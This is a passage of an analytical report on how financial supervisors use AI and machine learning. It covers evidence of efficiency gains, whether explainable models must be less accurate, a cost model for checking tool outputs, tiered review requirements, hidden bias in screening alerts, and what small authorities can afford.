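The largest reported improvement in finding problems comes from a simulation. Project Aurora, a BIS experiment, pooled artificial payment data from many banks and countries and searched them for networks of money launderers. It found up to three times as many complex schemes as the usual rules, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. If the rules produced 100 alerts, of which 5 were right, Aurora would at best produce 34, of which 15 were right. But part of the gain came from pooling the data, and the BIS says that pooling real payment data would face legal and technical obstacles.

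According to the BIS, central banks also report "considerable success" with machine learning. But people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. In an experiment published in July 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but users' impressions still can't replace measurement.

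Other published figures are targets. Bains and colleagues suggest that a project should aim for a target such as a set percentage increase in the number of loan files staff review each day. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) promises faster decisions and gives dates for its reforms, with progress reports in later years. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), sent to euro-area finance ministers that November, calls digital tools an important lever for efficiency but gives no figure.

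A supervisor could get better evidence with little extra effort by randomly assigning files to staff with and without the tool, then comparing hours spent and mistakes made. Bains and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy as well as time, but they propose a simple before-and-after comparison.

### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

In its October 2025 report to the G20, the BIS describes a general tension between accurate prediction and explainability, and concludes that reliable forecasts require accepting a black box.

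In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that for tabular data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a bank's capital ratio, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the inputs carefully. Analysts can also see what an interpretable model gets wrong and correct it, so it may end up more accurate. And when many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

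Rudin accepts that good interpretable models can be harder to build, because they take more computation and more knowledge of the subject. On her account, a supervisor that wants explainability often has to spend more of its designers' time rather than accept lower accuracy.

Credit data give some support to Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate than black-box models. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Radin describe a 2018 competition on home-equity loans. Rudin's team found that the accuracy of neural networks and traditional statistical models differed by less than 1%, within the margin of error. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven interpretable methods with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular data sets and found no strict trade-off between performance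 and interpretability.

Other comparisons do show a gap between complex and simple models. In Bank of England research, Bluwstein and colleagues tested whether models could tell the years shortly before a financial crisis from normal years. Given one year of each kind, the best tree-based model rated the pre-crisis year as riskier about 87% of the time, and logistic regression did so about 82% of the time. Alonso and Carbó's *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default* (2021) used loans from a large Spanish bank. It estimated that replacing a simple regression with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, could lower the bank's capital requirement by 12.4% to 17%. It also found that more complex models did not always predict better.

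Both of these gaps are measured against a regression, which is seldom the best interpretable model available. A plain regression can't capture the extra risk when two weaknesses together are worse than they suggest separately, unless its designers add a term for the combination. In the earlier example, the regression put Aldermere's chance of distress at 14% and the forest at 15%. If the designers multiply the odds by a further 1.07 whenever a bank has both weaknesses, the regression also gives 15%, and the bank can still check the calculation. Another interpretable model, the single decision tree in *A New Approach to Early Warning Systems for Smaller European Banks* (Bräuning, Malikkidou and colleagues, 2019), used only 12 variables and outperformed a logistic regression.

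The BIS is therefore right that accuracy and explainability can conflict, but wrong to present this conflict as unavoidable for every reliable forecast. A supervisor with tabular data should build the best interpretable model it can and measure how much better a black box performs before accepting one. Bains and colleagues go further, advising authorities to prefer simpler models even if they predict somewhat less well. That is sensible for a model that sets capital requirements, but less so for one that only helps staff decide where to look, since failing to flag a troubled bank can also lead to losses.

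A supervisor may be able to benefit from a more accurate model and still explain its decisions. Suppose an interpretable model finds 42 of 50 weak banks and a random forest finds 44. Staff could use the interpretable model for decisions and the forest as a challenger model, examining any bank on which the two disagree. If there are 15 such banks and each takes a day, the work would take one person three weeks and might find the two extra weak banks. The supervisor's letters to the banks examined would then rest on what staff found rather than on the forest's output.

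None of this helps much with text, because scorecards cannot process it. For text, an authority has to rely on checking the results against the documents.

### How long should a check take?

Suppose staff need two hours to review a file by hand, or 2,000 hours for 1,000 files. With an AI tool, they only check its result. A quick check takes 15 minutes and leaves 3% of decisions wrong. A thorough check against the evidence takes 30 minutes and leaves 1% wrong. Correcting each wrong decision takes 30 hours, including handling the firm's complaint and reviewing the file again.

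| Method | Hours of review | Hours of correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, assuming no errors | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Tool with quick checks | 250 | 30 × 30 = 900 | 1,150 |
| Tool with thorough checks | 500 | 10 × 30 = 300 | 800 |

The thorough check takes twice as long but saves 350 hours overall. This advantage depends on three of the assumptions:

- **The cost of an error.** The thorough checks take 250 extra hours and prevent 20 errors, so they save time only if an error costs more than 12.5 hours to correct. For a misfiled document, the quick check is better.
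- **The benefit of checking.** If thorough checks reduced errors only to 2.5%, the total would be 1,250 hours, which is worse than with quick checks. This could happen if reviewers saw explanations that made them more confident without helping them find mistakes.
- **The share of errors that come to light.** An error that nobody notices costs the supervisor no hours at all. If only a third of errors surface, the totals are 550 hours for quick checks and 600 for thorough ones, although the quick checks still produce three times as many wrong decisions.

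The last assumption is the most troubling, because firms don't complain about errors in their favour. Aldermere will contest an unjustified add-on of €120 million, but a bank will not object that the tool wrongly cleared it. A supervisor that measures only its own hours could therefore conclude that quick checks are efficient because it doesn't see its worst mistakes. To avoid this, it would have to review a random sample of finished files in full.

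Measuring errors in staff hours also leaves out the harm to other people. Correcting the decision to refuse Maria Keller might take an official 30 hours, but by then the bank may have appointed someone else. Depositors and taxpayers may bear the cost of a weak bank that the supervisor missed. The number of hours also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or all fall on the same small lenders.

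### Requirements that rise with the consequences

A supervisor doesn't have the staff to check every alert as carefully as a case that ends in a fine. If its tools raise 3,000 alerts a year and a full evidence file takes seven hours to prepare, preparing one for every alert would take 21,000 hours, or about a year's work for 13 people. If 20 cases end in a penalty, preparing files for only those would take 140 hours.

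FINMA's classification of its tools into yellow, red and black flags, as described by Amstad, offers a way to divide the work. **Yellow flags** come from screening sources such as news and social media, and are only starting points. A case becomes a **red flag** when there is a concrete suspicion. At this stage, FINMA's analysts use a heat map showing every order and completed trade in a Swiss-listed security during a trading session. It can reveal spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and then cancels them. Ideally, FINMA resolves the case at this stage with protective measures. **Black flags** are enforcement cases, in which FINMA assembles evidence that must stand up in court.

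Amstad uses the colours to describe what the tools do and doesn't attach separate duties to them. Bains and colleagues supply a scale of responsibility. For a low-impact tool, the head of the unit that uses it can answer for it. An intermediate one may need a coordinated team from several departments, while a committee of the authority's board could approve the most consequential tools before staff use them. Combining the two schemes with the legal duties and test results in earlier sections suggests requirements such as these:

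| Stage | Explanation | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow: screening | The main reasons for the alert, for staff | The score, the threshold, the model version and the firms it did not flag | An official decides whether to open a case, and others regularly test the whole tool |
| Red: investigation | The evidence for each suspicion, with its source | What investigators searched, including evidence in the firm's favour | An investigator looks for innocent explanations and checks the original data |
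| Black: enforcement | A full statement of reasons, including the method behind any amount | The complete file, with every output that contributed to the case | Someone who did not investigate the case decides it after hearing the firm |

How well a decision must be explained and recorded depends on its effect, whatever the authority calls it. Aldermere's add-on involves no misconduct, so it fits none of FINMA's colours, but a demand for €120 million needs as good an explanation and record as a fine does.

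### Alerts that firms never learn about

Screening is the weak point of such a scheme. Together, the alerts determine which firms the supervisor investigates, and therefore which firms it can punish. Yet each alert seems to need the least explanation, because it only prompts an official to look.

Suppose a supervisor's screening tool processes German-language news well and Italian-language news badly. The country has 400 firms in its German-speaking region and 100 in its Italian-speaking region, and 10% of each group break the rules. The tool flags 24 of the 40 German-speaking offenders and 2 of the 10 Italian-speaking ones. If the supervisor investigates every alert and fines every offender it finds, an offender's chance of a fine is 60% in the German-speaking region and 20% in the Italian-speaking region. All 26 fines are correct, and the statement of reasons for each could satisfy a court.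 Even a perfect review at the red and black stages would not reveal this difference between the regions.

An investigation can also harm innocent firms, because it takes up managers' time and may alarm customers who hear of it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a more serious case outside finance, in which the Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit applications for manual review. The model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Reviewing officials were not told why it had selected an application, so they could not see that the selection itself was discriminatory.

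Supervisors have good reason not to tell a firm about an alert straight away, because a trader who learns of it can destroy messages or change tactics. They have also always chosen whom to inspect without explaining themselves to everyone they considered. But they can still record their reasons and show them to someone independent. An internal auditor could compare alert rates across regions, languages and sizes of firm without warning any firm. Once a case is closed, the supervisor could tell the firm that a model had selected it and roughly why, unless this would help others to evade detection.

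Keeping records and testing the tool need not take much time. Software can save the score, the threshold and the model version automatically. If an auditor spends 80 hours testing each new version of the tool in the example, that is less than ten minutes for each of the 500 firms. Brief explanations of individual alerts are therefore enough for screening, provided that somebody examines the tool as a whole much more thoroughly. On the scale that Bains and colleagues propose, a tool that screens an entire market belongs in the middle or at the top, even if each alert belongs at the bottom.

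### What small authorities can afford

In November 2026, supervisors discussed the pressure to move quickly. Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) reports that authorities face the challenge of balancing agility with strong data and governance structures. An inspector can now build a useful tool in an afternoon. But if colleagues come to rely on it and the inspector leaves, the authority may be unable to explain decisions the tool influenced.

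The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), written by central banks in the Americas, recommends adapting governance as AI use develops and building on existing risk controls. It uses the "three lines of defence" model, in which the unit that uses a tool manages the tool's risks, a separate risk department checks that unit, and auditors check both. This model is easier to apply in a large central bank than at a supervisor with one data scientist.

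Small authorities are also at a disadvantage because much of the work a tool requires is the same however many files it handles. In the example of the 1,000 files, using the tool with thorough checks saves 1.2 hours per file compared with manual review. Suppose that testing, documenting and maintaining the tool takes another 600 hours a year. An authority then needs at least 500 files a year to break even. One with 200 files would spend 760 hours with the tool and 400 without it, so manual review would still be the better choice.

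More money would solve only part of the problem, because specialists are also scarce. In the IOSCO survey that Amstad presents, 63% of small authorities had a dedicated suptech budget, compared with 51% of all respondents, but such budgets can be small, and over half of all respondents named limited funds as the main barrier. In a survey cited by the BIS, nearly nine in ten central banks said recruitment had become harder. S&P Global reports that only 1.8% of supervisors in developing economies use AI widely.

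When specialists are scarce, Bains and colleagues advise authorities to prioritise a supervisor who defines the task, a data scientist and a software engineer. This team may be enough to build a tool, but it leaves nobody independent to test it. Several small authorities could share a tester, or each could test another's tool on invented cases so that no confidential data cross a border. Sharing a tool would also spread the fixed work of upkeep. If three authorities with 200 files each shared a tool and its 600 hours of upkeep, they would together save 120 hours a year.

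Bains and colleagues also describe a quick test for deciding whether to start a project. A project earns one point each for valuable data, staff who can use them, suitable technology and a solution that complies with law and ethics. A project with three points needs critical adjustments. A supervisor should be stricter about legal and ethical compliance, because good data and technology can't make up for a decision it can't lawfully justify. If an authority can't yet explain a complex model, it can start with a scorecard, which one person can build in a spreadsheet and a colleague can check by hand.
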